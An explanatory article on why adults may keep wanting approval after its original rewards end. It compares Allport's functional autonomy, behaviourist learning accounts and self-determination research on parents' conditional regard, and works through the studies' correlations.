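# Contingent approval and the internalized need for approval in human development

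## What it means to want approval for its own sake

The need for approval is a lasting disposition to seek other people's approval or avoid their disapproval. A parent who approves of a child usually also smiles, plays and stays close. Many parents show more of this affection when a child behaves or performs as they hope, or less when the child falls short. Psychologists call both practices conditional regard. Since at least the 1930s, they have disagreed about how people can go on wanting something after it no longer serves the purpose for which they first wanted it, and approval is one of the harder cases to explain.

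In an invented example, nine-year-old Ruth has a father who is warm on evenings when she brings home a high mark and distant when she doesn't, so she studies. At thirty-five she is a hospital pharmacist. Her father no longer reacts to grades and is about equally kind whatever she does. Ruth still takes courses she doesn't need, and a mark of 85 spoils her weekend.

At nine, Ruth wants the mark because it pleases her father, and she wants him pleased because of the warmth that follows. Both motives are instrumental, meaning that she wants each thing for what it brings. If the chain ends somewhere, perhaps at the warmth, she wants that last thing for its own sake, and her motive is terminal. A self-sustaining motive is one that continues after the benefits that first supported it have gone. The term goes back to the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), who in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*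 described adult motives as "self-sustaining, contemporary systems" that grew out of earlier motives but no longer depend on them.

The definition must also require that no new outside benefit has replaced the first. If the first benefit has gone but Ruth now studies because her hospital promotes people with certificates, her studying is not self-sustaining.

Even with the rider, a self-sustaining desire is not necessarily terminal, that is, a desire for something for its own sake. An inborn wish for company would be terminal without ever having been a means to anything. And if Ruth studies because she feels guilty when she doesn't, her studying is still a means of relieving guilt, even though nobody else rewards her for it.

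It also matters which motive has become independent of the one it first served. Allport mentions a student who takes up a subject to please his parents and ends up absorbed in it for life. He stays interested in the subject after he has lost the wish to please. Ruth's case bears on approval only if she still wants approval itself.

### Wanting approval and keeping the standard

Two different kinds of adult could fit the description of Ruth so far. One still wants other people's approval, now from tutors and colleagues instead of her father. The other judges herself by her father's standard and may care very little what her tutor thinks. If nobody else ever learned of the 85, the first Ruth would be far less upset by it, but the second would have just as bad a weekend.

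Both arise through internalization, the process by which a person comes to enforce or endorse a demand that began outside. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, treats the difference between enforcing and endorsing as a matter of degree. *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019) defines extrinsic motivation as the pursuit of outcomes separable from the activity itself. The theory divides this motivation into four types along a continuum from least to most internalized. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) illustrates most of the continuum with three imaginary girls on the weekend before a biology exam.

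- External regulation: the girl acts because of rewards, punishments or demands from others. She sits in front of the textbook because her parents press her to, and takes in little.
- Introjected regulation: she acts under inner pressure, to feel worthy or to avoid guilt and shame, without endorsing the reason for the act. She studies hard and nobody makes her, but she feels she has no choice, because she must prove herself and live up to her family's standards.
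- Identified regulation: she accepts the value of the act as her own. She wants to be a vet, and the exam matters for that.
- Integrated regulation: the value she has accepted also fits the rest of what she values and how she sees herself. The future vet would qualify if her ambition sat comfortably with everything else she cares about.

Intrinsic motivation is distinct from the four types of extrinsic motivation. A girl who reads the chapter because she finds biology interesting is studying for its own sake. People mix these reasons, as Ryan and Deci (2020) note in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*. The same pupil can study both because her parents pressure her and because she pressures herself.

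Ruth looks externally regulated at nine and introjected at thirty-five. But the continuum classifies reasons for doing something, such as studying, and includes approval only as one outcome a person might want. Deci and colleagues list gaining approval alongside receiving a reward and avoiding guilt. The continuum has no category for the wish for approval itself, so placing Ruth's studying on it doesn't show whether she wants approval as a means or as an end.

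The standard questionnaire makes this worse because it puts the two Ruths on one scale. *The Self-Regulation Questionnaires* (2022), a manual for measures in this tradition, includes a children's form on schoolwork with nine introjected items. Four concern other people's opinions, such as wanting the teacher to think one is a good student, and five concern the child's opinion of herself, such as feeling ashamed when the work isn't done. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, and the scale score is the average. A child who fully endorses the first four items and fully rejects the other five gets 2.33, while a child with the opposite answers gets 2.67, so their scores barely differ.

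Wanting the teacher to "say nice things about me" counts as external regulation. *The Pursuit of Self-Esteem and Its Motivational Implications* (Van der Kaap-Deeder, Wouters and colleagues, 2016) also puts the pursuit of social approval in that category. *The Emotional Costs of Parents' Conditional Regard* (Assor, Roth and Deci, 2004), however, describes introjection as driven by a desire for feelings of both general social approval and self-worth. A finding about introjection may therefore concern either Ruth, so it helps to check the items before deciding which.

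### Four tests of a self-sustaining motive

The simplest test is to remove the payoff and see whether the behaviour continues, but other payoffs may remain. Germany ended its general mask mandate in April 2022. The following winter, Tögel and Kuhbandner (2026), in *Fear and the internalization of external regulation*, asked 445 people, nearly all of them students, to imagine entering a supermarket where some shoppers wore masks. Each extra point on a four-point scale of fear of COVID-19 was associated with 2.5 times the odds of choosing to wear one. The researchers treat continued wearing as a sign of internalization. But ending the mandate removed only the legal penalty, and a frightened shopper could still want a mask for protection against the virus. Similarly, Ruth's father may have stopped rewarding her marks while her colleagues still admire them.

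A delayed payoff can also be mistaken for one that has ended. Van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that put people's self-esteem at stake in a task and then left them free to continue or stop. Those who had received no feedback, or none that was positive, kept going, while persistence faded among those who had heard they did well. The participants seem to have wanted a good evaluation more than they wanted to do the task.

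Another way to tell the two Ruths apart is to see whether she slackens when nobody can see her work. If she does, she has probably not internalized her father's standard. This doesn't show that she wants approval only for its benefits, because someone who wanted approval purely for its own sake would also slacken, since unseen work earns none. A better test of why she wants approval is whether she cares about the good opinion of people who can do nothing for her, such as a stranger on a train.

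A motive might instead persist when it harms the ends it once served. Allport describes a businessman who has long been financially secure but works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans. Similarly, a person might first seek approval to keep others close, then seek it so insistently that they leave. Such persistence is strong evidence that the motive no longer brings a net benefit, but the person may mistakenly believe that it does. Deci and Ryan (2000) observe that most contemporary theories of motivation hold that people persist at what they *believe* will bring the outcomes they want. Ruth may believe, wrongly, that one more certificate will win her father over.

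The last test is therefore whether the motive persists when the person knows all this. Ruth can say where the habit came from, that the warmth no longer depends on it, and what she gives up for it, but she still signs up for the next course. Allport cites the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia to a childhood fright by a locomotive but stayed just as afraid.

A motive that passes every test is self-sustaining, but it may not be terminal. Ruth, for example, could be studying to quiet her guilt. If a pill removed the guilt and changed nothing else, and she would then stop caring what people thought of her, she wants approval as a way to relieve guilt rather than for its own sake.

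### What the four views predict

There are four competing explanations for cases like Ruth's. The first is that people initially seek approval to get care and comfort, and after long practice want it for itself, an example of what Allport called functional autonomy. The second, from research on conditional regard, is that love that depends on performance leaves a child with an inner pressure that continues without the parent. The third is that concern for others' regard is inborn, as in Mark Leary's sociometer account, which describes self-esteem as an internal gauge of how far others accept us. The fourth is that adults still seek approval for what it brings, including the advantages of looking good or able, which researchers call image motivation.

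None of their proponents set out predictions in quite this form, but the expectations follow fairly directly.

| View | The payoff stops | Nobody is watching | It harms its old ends | The person knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned means become ends | The wish continues | Effort continues only if the standard has become an end too | The wish continues | The wish continues |
| Conditional love produces inner pressure | Effort continues, mainly in people whose parents loved on conditions | Effort continues, because the guilt comes from inside | Effort continues, with distress | Effort continues until self-worth stops depending on it |
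| Concern for regard is inborn | The wish continues, whatever the parents did | Effort weakens, since nobody can accept or reject | The wish continues, like a taste for sugar in a diabetic | The wish continues |
| Approval is sought for what it brings | Effort fades once every payoff has gone | Effort drops | Effort stops when costs exceed gains | Effort stops |

Most of the table contrasts the fourth view with the other three. Defenders of that view can explain any persistence by proposing a hidden payoff. If relief from guilt counts as a payoff, the fourth view includes the second, and no test can distinguish them. The dispute is substantive only if "what it brings" means benefits from other people.

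Comparing upbringings does more to distinguish the first three explanations. Suppose Ruth has a sister whom their father loved just as warmly after a bad mark. The sister should want approval about as much as Ruth does if the wish for it is inborn, but should feel much less pressure if conditional love produces that pressure. Allport's principle gives a less definite prediction, since even a child loved unconditionally gets plenty of practice at enjoying approval alongside other comforts.

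### How to read a correlation

Much of the evidence on upbringing consists of correlations. A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line; 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring *r* gives the proportion of variance, the spread of scores across people, that the two measures share.

In *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization*, Ryan and Connell (1989) asked 355 American schoolchildren why they did their homework. Agreement with "because the teacher will yell" correlated at *r* = .30 with agreement with "because I'd be ashamed", so the two answers share about 9% of their variance. If the scores were normally distributed, about six in ten of the children in the top half on one reason would also be in the top half on the other, compared with five in ten by chance.

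In Ryan and Connell's first survey, fear of being yelled at correlated at .30 with shame, .12 with wanting to learn and −.16 with finding homework fun, a decline consistent with a continuum from outside pressure to enjoyment. But they used the same survey to discard eight of their 34 reasons, some because they broke the pattern, so the fit is partly a result of their selection. *Testing a Continuum Structure of Self-Determined Motivation*, by Howard, Gagné and Bureau, provides a stricter test, pooling 486 samples with over 205,000 people. The order largely held, but identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation correlated with one another at between .82 and .91, which is 67% to 83% shared variance, and the analysis did not support measuring integrated regulation separately. Introjection was as close to the autonomous types as to external regulation, which weakens the case for the usual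 practice of grouping it with external regulation as "controlled" motivation.

Even a large correlation does not show what causes what. Teachers who yell may make children ashamed, or children who are quick to feel shame may also be quick to expect yelling. A strict home could produce both, and a habit of ticking "very true" for every item could raise the scores for both. The same problem applies to Ruth. If adults who crave approval report that their parents' approval was more conditional, the parents may have created the craving. But people who crave approval may also remember coolness that a sister in the same house never noticed. Or an anxious temperament may run in the family and shape both the father's behaviour and the daughter's.

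## The view that learned means become ends

When Allport wrote in 1937, many psychologists traced every adult motive to a few instincts or infantile drives. One theory attributed both a mother's care and a collector's passion for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct. Allport agreed that motives start somewhere simple, most likely in the bodily tensions of infancy, but he argued that these origins don't sustain the adult motive. On this view, the link between Ruth's studying and her father is "historical, not functional", so it explains how she started but not why she signs up for another course.

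Allport's example of a good workman comes closest to Ruth's case. High standards no longer bring the man security or praise, and may even lose him money when shoddy building is common, but he still can't do a slipshod job. He resembles the Ruth who has kept her father's standard, not the one who still wants approval. Other people's opinion also stops being the motive in several of Allport's other examples, as it does for the student who first studied to please his parents. Taunts first drive a musician to practise, and fear of the neighbours first keeps a reluctant mother at her child's side, but the musician becomes devoted to music and the mother to her child.

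Allport also cites experiments in which behaviour outlasted its first cause. Willard Olson painted rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats scratched to clean it off. He repeated the treatment four days later. A month after the first treatment, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still making a great many cleaning movements. Allport concedes that the experiment doesn't show whether the scratching was permanent. In another experiment, rats that had learned a task while hungry often performed it after eating their fill.

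The experiments don't show that the rats had acquired a new desire. Allport's later definition, which Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote from his 1961 textbook, requires the tension behind an acquired motive to differ in kind from the tension it grew out of. A rat that scratches an ear that no longer itches may just be scratching out of habit.

### McDougall's objection

William McDougall, who traced all motives to instincts, had attacked an earlier version of the idea in 1920. If practice turns means into ends, he argued, the skills we practise most should become our strongest motives. But adults, who have practised walking and dressing to perfection, still walk to get somewhere and dress to go out.

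Allport thought this a good objection and narrowed his claim. A toddler who is learning to walk does walk for the sake of it, and loses the urge once walking becomes automatic. So only unfinished pursuits have force of their own. He points to experiments in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and went back to them even against considerable opposition. A scholar or a craftsman never finishes, because there is always another problem or a better joint to cut. (A footnote allows that some people do seem to walk or talk for its own sake, which blurs the rule.)

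Approval looks like a good fit because nobody secures it permanently. The next colleague may always disapprove, or the next exam may go badly. Allport's reply also suggests that people who have never felt sure of approval should want it most, whereas a child certain of her father's good opinion has, in a sense, finished the task of securing it.

But many unfinished pursuits never become ends. A tenant who has to pay rent every month for life doesn't come to love paying it. Being unfinished may be necessary for a means to become an end, but it isn't enough, and Allport doesn't say what else is needed.

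### Approval as a conditioned reinforcer

Behaviourists had a rival explanation that did not require means to become ends. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. Food is reinforcing without training, whereas a conditioned reinforcer works because it has accompanied other rewards. For example, if a light comes on each time a hungry pigeon gets food, the pigeon will later learn to do things that turn on the light, even when no food follows. On this account, a parent's smile becomes reinforcing because it precedes food, comfort and help.

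The behaviourist B. F. Skinner classed approval as a *generalized* reinforcer, one that has accompanied many different rewards. A light that has signalled only food has little effect on a pigeon that is full, but a smile still works on a child who has just eaten, because the child may want help or company. Money has the same advantage. Skinner wrote in *Cumulative Record* that behaviour that wins attention, approval and affection "may come to dominate the repertoire of the individual" (passage posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation in 2024). Browning warns that "generalized" does not mean "universal", since praise may work well on one person and hardly at all on another.

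Some of the comforts a child associates with a smile may come from sources other than food. Harry Harlow's infant monkeys clung to a cloth "mother" even when a wire one fed them. This makes little difference to the behaviourist account, which requires only some reward that the child already wants.

Allport and Skinner both thought that people learn to want approval, but they differed over whether the earlier rewards still matter. Skinner held that a light paired with food soon loses its power over a pigeon if the food stops. Yet he also observed that people seek approval when nothing further follows, and that a miser may starve rather than spend his money. He offered little to explain why approval, unlike the light, keeps its effect after the rewards stop.

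Some evidence that backing matters comes from programmes in which patients or pupils earn tokens to exchange for treats. According to *Token Reinforcement*, from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, behaviour changed when researchers removed the tokens or handed out tokens they hadn't paired with anything. Unlike approval, however, tokens have an explicit exchange rate.

On the behaviourist account, a person can also want something for its own sake without that wish lasting on its own. A child might enjoy her father's smile with no thought of what comes next, yet stop wanting it once smiles no longer led to anything else.

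### What twenty minutes alone does to approval

Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer tested whether children's response to approval behaves like hunger. In *The effect of brief social deprivation on behaviors for a social reinforcer* (Gewirtz and Baer, 1958) and a follow-up the same year, an adult watched a child play a marble-sorting game with two possible responses, then praised whichever one the child had chosen less. *Social Reinforcer Effectiveness Under Isolation and Task Reversal Conditions* (Grimes, 1971) summarises the results. Four- and five-year-olds shifted further towards the praised response if they had first spent 20 minutes alone. The follow-up added children who had first drawn and cut out shapes while an adult approved and encouraged them. Praise had the most effect after isolation and the least after approval. Children also made the most unprompted bids for attention after isolation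 and the fewest after approval, as *Imitation of complex social responses under conditions of prior positive social interaction* (Sherer, 1971) notes.

*Differential satiation for a social reinforcing stimulus* reports a finer-grained experiment, in which groups received a social reward 4, 12, 30 or 60 times before a learning task that used the same reward. Only the groups that had received it 4 or 12 times learned the task.

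Gewirtz concluded that children have a "social drive". In Sherer's summary, they acquire it by repeatedly associating people with food and comfort, but it then becomes as intense as hunger and independent of it. This is close to the idea of functional autonomy, expressed in behaviourist terms.

Critics asked what the 20 minutes alone had done to the children. Perhaps isolation made them anxious, and anxious children try harder for any reward. Sherer cites an experiment by Endo (1968) that supported this for middle-class children, whose performance improved after isolation whether or not the reward was social. But Dorwart, Ezerman and colleagues (1963), in *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement*, found that among 49 first-grade boys, isolation helped only when the reward was social. Boredom seems a weaker explanation, because when Hill and Stevenson gave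 some isolated children toys, these children responded to praise nearly as strongly as those left with nothing.

Simple familiarity might explain why plentiful praise loses its effect. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes animals that worked less and less within a session to switch on a light, even though light can't fill them up as food does. In *Children with Autism show Atypical Preference for Non-social Stimuli*, the typically developing children responded less over successive sessions for both adults' faces and geometric images.

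The strongest evidence against a general drive for approval is that the effect of earlier praise depends on who gave it. *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* describes 40 third graders who heard an adult say "good" either 2 or 16 times in ten minutes. The difference affected how well "good" worked as a reward afterwards only if the same adult said it. A general drive should not depend on the person in this way, just as a hungry child will eat no matter who serves the meal. *Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* found, with 74 third graders, that information about how often the adult said "good" could produce the effect. The children may therefore have been judging how much "good" meant from that adult, since a child learns little about how she is doing from someone who praises everything.

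The pattern also did not appear in every study. In *Ses differences in effects of brief social satiation* (1974), "good" worked as a reward for lower-class children, but the effect of how often they had heard it beforehand was only a non-significant trend.

Even if Gewirtz was right about the drive, these experiments can't show that children learned it. Thirst, which isn't learned, also grows with deprivation. The experiments also varied how much approval children had recently received, whereas Allport and Skinner disagreed about what happens when approval continues but leads to nothing else.

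### How fast learned value should fade

A simple learning rule gives the behaviourist prediction for that case. Let *V* be the value a child has learned to place on approval, and let *λ* (lambda) be what follows it: 1 if warmth follows, 0 if nothing does. After each occasion,

*V* ← *V* + 0.2(*λ* − *V*)

The child moves her expectation a fifth of the way toward what she got. This is a simplified form of a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, and the fraction is only illustrative.

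After one pairing of approval with warmth, *V* rises from 0 to 0.2. It reaches 0.36 after two pairings, about 0.49 after three, and about 0.89 after ten. If approval then comes ten times without warmth, *V* drops to 0.71, then 0.57, and ends at about 0.10. Psychologists call this decline *extinction*.

Under this rule, a child who has had ten thousand pairings should lose interest in approval almost as fast as a child who has had ten, because *V* can never exceed 1 and ten empty approvals bring even a value of 1 down to about 0.11. If long practice does make approval an end in itself, as Allport's view requires, it must do so in a way the rule leaves out.

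Under this rule, extinction erases the original learning, but the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* describes extinction as further learning, which may leave the original in place. In *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, Epstein (1980) gave pigeons food regardless of what they did. When the free food stopped, they began pecking again at a high rate. Ruth's father is now kind whatever she does. If he turned cold, her old efforts to please him might come back even if they no longer worked.

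### Why the wish might last anyway

The most obvious reason is that approval still sometimes brings benefits. If one approval in four brought some benefit, *V* would fluctuate around 0.25 instead of falling to zero. This is probably the usual situation for adults, whose colleagues and friends treat them better when they approve of them, but a wish for approval that depends on these benefits is not self-sustaining.

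Irregular reward can also slow extinction once the reward stops, contrary to the simple rule. Under that rule, if warmth had followed only half of the father's approvals, *V* would start near 0.5 and fall to about 0.05 after ten approvals without warmth, so the wish should vanish sooner. Animals often show the reverse. Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, measured rats' fear of a signal by how far it stopped them pressing a bar. The fear took longer to extinguish if the signal had only sometimes come with something unpleasant, and the difference grew when Hilton inserted a long uneventful stretch early in training. A natural explanation is that an animal used to gaps is slow to notice that a gap has become permanent. A daughter whose father's warmth has returned after several cold months may likewise wait a long time for it to return again. This is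 an analogy from fear in rats, and it would explain only a delay, since the rats' fear did eventually fade.

A habit, by contrast, is a response that a familiar setting triggers whether or not the person still wants the result. Habit may explain why Allport's well-fed rats ran, and why other rats he describes kept taking a long path for a time after learning a shorter one. The arrival of September might likewise be enough to make Ruth enrol each year. But habit can't explain why an 85 spoils her weekend, or why someone who moves abroad soon works out what the new neighbours admire. Habit preserves particular actions, whereas a person who wants approval will change her actions to get it.

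Avoidance learning better explains decades of persistence. In 1953, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne described dogs that learned to jump a barrier when a light warned of a coming shock. Dogs trained this way can keep jumping long after the shock has been switched off. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2016) recounts the early explanation, two-factor theory, in which the animal learns to fear the signal and relief from that fear then rewards the escape. By the mid-1980s the study of avoidance had fallen out of favour, after criticism of both the theory and the experiments. One difficulty is that, under the theory's learning rule, fear of the light should weaken each time it comes on without a shock, and the dog should jump less as a result.

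The difficulty is smaller if the dog has learned specifically that staying put leads to a shock. A dog that always jumps never tests this. Without a new outcome from staying put, the rule doesn't update *V*, so an expectation of 0.89 stays at 0.89. *Applications of Respondent Conditioning*, another textbook chapter, similarly explains that phobias persist because people who avoid a feared social setting never find out that it is harmless.

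Someone who agrees with everyone, apologises early and over-prepares for every meeting is like the dog. Disapproval seems disastrous to her, and she avoids it so thoroughly that she never learns otherwise. Each meeting that goes well seems to confirm that she needed to prepare that much. Telling her, correctly, that nothing terrible will happen may not help much, so her persistence after being told is weaker evidence than it first appears that she wants approval for its own sake.

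Animals do not always persist like this. In one experiment (abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club), three rats that had pressed a bar to avoid shocks stopped pressing within one four-hour session after the shocks ended. They kept pressing longer when a warning had come before the shock, and people usually get a warning of disapproval, such as a frown or a slow reply to a message.

A motive of this kind is instrumental, however long it lasts. The person wants approval because she expects harm without it. That expectation should weaken if she risks disapproval and no harm comes, which is the idea behind therapies that expose people to disapproval. To support his claim, Allport would need an example of someone who has risked disapproval many times, no longer expects any harm, gains nothing from being liked, and still minds what a stranger thinks of her. His paper gives no such example,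 and an inborn wish for approval would also explain one.

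## The view that conditional parental love produces inner pressure

Someone who over-prepares for every meeting may dread a poor performance because it would make her feel worthless, even if nobody else minded. The American psychotherapist Carl Rogers traced this kind of dread to childhood. In the 1950s he argued that when parents' regard depends on what a child does, the child forms "conditions of worth", beliefs that she deserves love and respect only if she meets certain requirements. He thought these beliefs lowered her self-esteem and made her less willing to explore.

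Assor (2018), in *Parental Conditional Regard*, illustrates the experience with the boy in Khaled Hosseini's novel *The Kite Runner*, who resolves to win a tournament and show his father "once and for all that his son was worthy". According to the psychoanalytic writer Alice Miller, the satisfaction of such a victory fades and the child keeps striving, because the child wants love that doesn't depend on winning. Allport had said that only unfinished pursuits keep their force, and on Miller's account this one can't be finished, because winning can't provide that love.

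### How a parent's condition becomes the child's own

Self-determination theory turned these ideas into a sequence of steps that researchers could measure. It assumes people have three innate needs: competence, autonomy (feeling that one's actions are freely chosen) and relatedness (feeling close to important people and unconditionally accepted by them). *Parental conditional regard* (Haines and Schutte, 2022) describes how conditional regard puts autonomy and relatedness in conflict.

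Suppose that nine-year-old Ruth would rather spend the evening drawing than studying. Studying keeps her father's warmth but means giving up her choice, while drawing risks losing that warmth. Even if she studies, her need for closeness isn't fully met, because she knows that his warmth depends on her mark. Extra closeness can't make up for the lost autonomy either. Kanat-Maymon, Shoshani and Roth (2021), in *Conditional Regard in the Classroom*, compare trying to do so to watering a plant more often because it lacks sunlight.

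Ruth then starts to apply her father's rule to herself. He thought more of her after a high mark, and now she thinks more of herself after one. She feels compelled to study even when he isn't there, and a bad mark makes her ashamed. A good mark pleases her only briefly, because the next exam is coming. This is introjected regulation, and according to the theory, it typically comes from conditional regard.

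If relatedness includes unconditional acceptance, conditional regard frustrates it by definition. But it takes evidence to show that children whose parents love them conditionally feel more inner pressure, and that this pressure makes them persist.

### What students and mothers recalled

Assor and colleagues tested these claims in two studies. In the first, 124 mothers of university students rated statements about their own parents, such as "my mother's affection for me depended on my academic success". Women who remembered their parents' affection as more conditional tended to have lower current self-esteem (*r* = −.19 for their mothers' affection and −.31 for their fathers'). They also tended to value autonomy support less, meaning guiding children by taking their perspective, giving reasons and allowing choice (−.24 and −.26).

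The daughters separately rated how far their mothers' affection had depended on their schoolwork. Their ratings correlated with the mothers' accounts of the grandmothers at .21 and of the grandfathers at .36, which is 4% and 13% shared variance. These correlations are more convincing than the others because they compare reports from two people. A mother's low mood might worsen both her memories of her parents and her self-esteem scores, but it is less likely to change her daughter's answers. The mothers seem to have repeated a practice that had done them no good. Assor and colleagues suggest that the mothers had introjected the practice itself, but didn't ask them whether they felt compelled to use it. The mothers may simply have copied what they knew, and shared genes could also contribute to the correlations.

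In the second study, 110 students answered questions about four kinds of behaviour. For each one, they reported how much their parents' affection had depended on it, whether they now felt an inner compulsion to do it ("my need to study hard controls me"), whether they felt they had a choice, and how often they had done it in the past year. The table shows how the other three answers correlated with parents' conditional regard, with the figure for mothers first.

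| Behaviour | Inner compulsion | Felt choice | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding anger, fear and sadness | .51 / .32 | −.25 / −.29 | .20 / .32 |
| Helping others | .53 / .38 | .00 / −.07 | .16 / .15 |
| Schoolwork | .15 / .35 | −.26 / −.03 | −.06 / .05 |
| Sport | .20 / .21 | −.05 / .06 | .19 / .21 |

Conditional regard correlated with more compulsion in all eight cases, although the correlation of .15 for mothers and schoolwork could be due to chance. It correlated with less felt choice in only three. Assor and colleagues found the most consistent results for hiding emotions, perhaps because hiding an emotion requires people to stop something they are already inclined to do, whereas studying or practising a sport only requires them to start.

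The links with behaviour were weaker, with at most 10% shared variance. Students whose parents' affection had depended on school success, as in Ruth's case, studied essentially no more than the others, though their self-esteem fluctuated more (.38 for mothers and .25 for fathers). Assor and colleagues suspect that coursework demands largely determine how hard students work. The sample may also hide an effect, because everyone in it had done well enough at school to reach university.

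To test whether compulsion explained the link between conditional regard and behaviour, the researchers compared that link before and after holding compulsion constant. In the analysis of mothers and hidden emotions, regard predicted compulsion at .51 and compulsion predicted behaviour at .66, so the indirect link through compulsion was about .34 (.51 × .66). The remaining direct link was −.15. Together they make .19, close to the .22 the researchers found before adding compulsion. Five of the six analyses fitted this pattern, in which conditional regard leads to the behaviour only through compulsion.

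For helping others, the remaining link was clearly negative (−.26 for mothers and −.31 for fathers). Assor and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that conditional regard also damages willing motivation. That explanation has little support, because in the same data conditional regard had almost no relation to whether students felt they had a choice about helping.

The students described pressure they felt years after the childhoods they recalled, and the mothers were already middle-aged, which fits the idea that the effects outlast the original treatment. But neither study measured whether the parents' affection was still conditional. A student whose father still goes quiet after a poor exam has an outside reason to study, whether or not the student has also internalized the pressure.

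The sample questions about compulsion also include nothing about other people's opinions. They fit Ruth insofar as she has kept her father's standard, but they cover little of her wish for her tutors to think well of her.

### Adding affection and withholding it

Parents can give extra affection after a child succeeds (positive conditional regard) or withdraw affection after the child fails (negative conditional regard). In *The Emotional and Academic Consequences of Parental Conditional Regard*, Roth, Assor and colleagues (2009) expected a child promised extra affection to adopt the parent's demand and feel pressure to meet it, because the promise is partly supportive. A child faced with withdrawal would instead resent the parent and stop trying, because withdrawal feels like rejection.

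Researchers asked 169 Israeli ninth-graders about their parents' current behaviour, to avoid relying on distant memories, and asked teachers how the pupils worked. For schoolwork, conditional positive regard correlated with compulsion at .25 for mothers and .27 for fathers, compared with .12 and .17 for conditional negative regard. Teachers saw slightly more disengagement in pupils who reported negative regard (.17 and .16), but not in those who reported positive regard (.02 and .05).

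The outcomes linked to conditional positive and negative regard differed less than the theory suggests. Resentment of mothers was about as closely linked to positive regard for schoolwork (.30) as to negative regard (.33). Across all the outcomes, only 9 of 24 comparisons between the two practices showed a significant difference. Mothers who used one practice also tended to use the other.

Conditional positive regard didn't produce especially good studying either. It was linked to a focus on grades (.16 for mothers and .20 for fathers), and one item in that measure describes a pupil who "often argues for better grades" without learning from mistakes. Pupils whose mothers showed them more affection for hiding anger suppressed it more (.29) but also reported more trouble controlling it (.23).

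A second study, with 156 ninth-graders, compared positive conditional regard with autonomy support. Pupils imagined a disagreement with each parent, for example over whether they were working hard enough, and rated how much the parent would try to understand them and explain the reasons. They also rated whether their parents enjoyed learning. Teachers saw more interest in schoolwork among pupils with autonomy-supportive parents (correlations of .17 to .27) and slightly less among those who reported positive conditional regard (−.14 and −.11).

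Parents' support for autonomy, such as explaining their reasons, was also associated with pupils feeling more choice about schoolwork, but it was almost unrelated to compulsion (−.02 to .06). This fits poorly with a theory that places pressure and choice towards opposite ends of one continuum. It also suggests that parents who explain their reasons but keep their affection conditional may not relieve the pressure.

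### The pooled evidence

Haines and Schutte combined 31 samples totaling 11,404 people. One outcome they examined was contingent self-worth, which is self-esteem that rises and falls with success in a particular domain.

| Outcome | Samples | Overall *r* | Positive regard | Negative regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introjected regulation | 5 | .33 | .33 | .20 |
| Contingent self-worth | 12 | .29 | .29 | .30 |
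| Depressive symptoms | 4 | .22 | .07 | .40 |
| Closeness to parents, friends or partners | 11 | −.24 | −.22 | −.27 |

The difference between positive and negative regard was significant for introjection and depression, but not for the other two outcomes. Haines and Schutte explain the difference much as Roth and colleagues do. A child who gets extra warmth for meeting a demand has a reason to adopt it, whereas a child who loses affection may become resentful and give up. Loss of affection also resembles parental rejection, which other research has linked to depression in children.

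The evidence on introjection comes from only five of the 31 samples, totaling 683 people. All five come from work by Assor, Roth or both with their collaborators, and only two measured negative regard separately. For depression, the same three samples measured both positive and negative regard. Negative regard had the higher correlation in each (.47 against .16, .48 against −.15, and .27 against .12), so the direction of the difference is consistent even if its size is uncertain. Results for closeness varied widely. In the largest sample, of 646 young adults, the correlations ranged from −.12 to .09.

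Positive regard has a correlation of only .07 with depression, which is a difficulty for the theory. If inner pressure causes the harm, positive regard should be linked to depression, because it has the stronger link to pressure. The correlation may be low because people whose self-esteem depends on success feel fine until they fail.

A large German project gives this some support. The researchers sorted 3,891 pupils aged 9 to 19 by how they described a parent's response to their marks. About 58% reported little positive or negative conditional regard, 27% reported only the positive kind, 15% reported both, and about 1% reported only the negative kind.

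Pupils who reported both kinds of conditional regard had the lowest self-esteem and the most depressive symptoms. Those who reported only positive conditional regard were no more depressed or anxious about tests than pupils who reported little of either. But their self-esteem depended more on their schoolwork, and they cared more about looking clever and not looking stupid. The project didn't track what happened when they failed.

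It also asked parents, whose average age was 45, to recall their own upbringing. Parents who remembered only positive regard had about the same low self-esteem as those who remembered both kinds, and it depended about as much on their children's achievements. Only 240 parents answered these questions. Still, a father whose self-esteem depends on his daughter's marks has an obvious motive to make his affection depend on them too. Assor mentions some research that found such parents more likely to use conditional regard, which may be one way the practice passes between generations.

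Very few pupils in the German data reported negative regard alone. When researchers estimate its separate effect by holding positive regard constant, the result therefore depends partly on their statistical model.

### Two children in the same home

Researchers in this field define conditional regard by what the child perceives, so Haines and Schutte left parents' reports out of their analysis. A father may believe he loves his daughters equally whatever they do, but his regard still counts as conditional if one of them feels otherwise.

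For *They always disfavor me!*, Steffgen, Otterpohl and colleagues (2025) surveyed 201 pairs of siblings living together in Germany, with average ages of about 12 and 15. Both children rated their mother's conditional regard over schoolwork and showing anger, as well as their own rivalry and quarrels. The siblings' answers agreed only slightly. Children who perceived more conditional regard reported more conflict, and this link was mediated by competition and the feeling that their mother preferred the other child. Positive regard was also associated with feeling favoured, but feeling favoured didn't explain the conflict.

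A child's view of the mother mainly predicted that child's own view of the sibling relationship, not the sibling's. The mother may really have treated the two differently, but a child who generally feels unfairly treated might also describe both the mother and the sibling more negatively.

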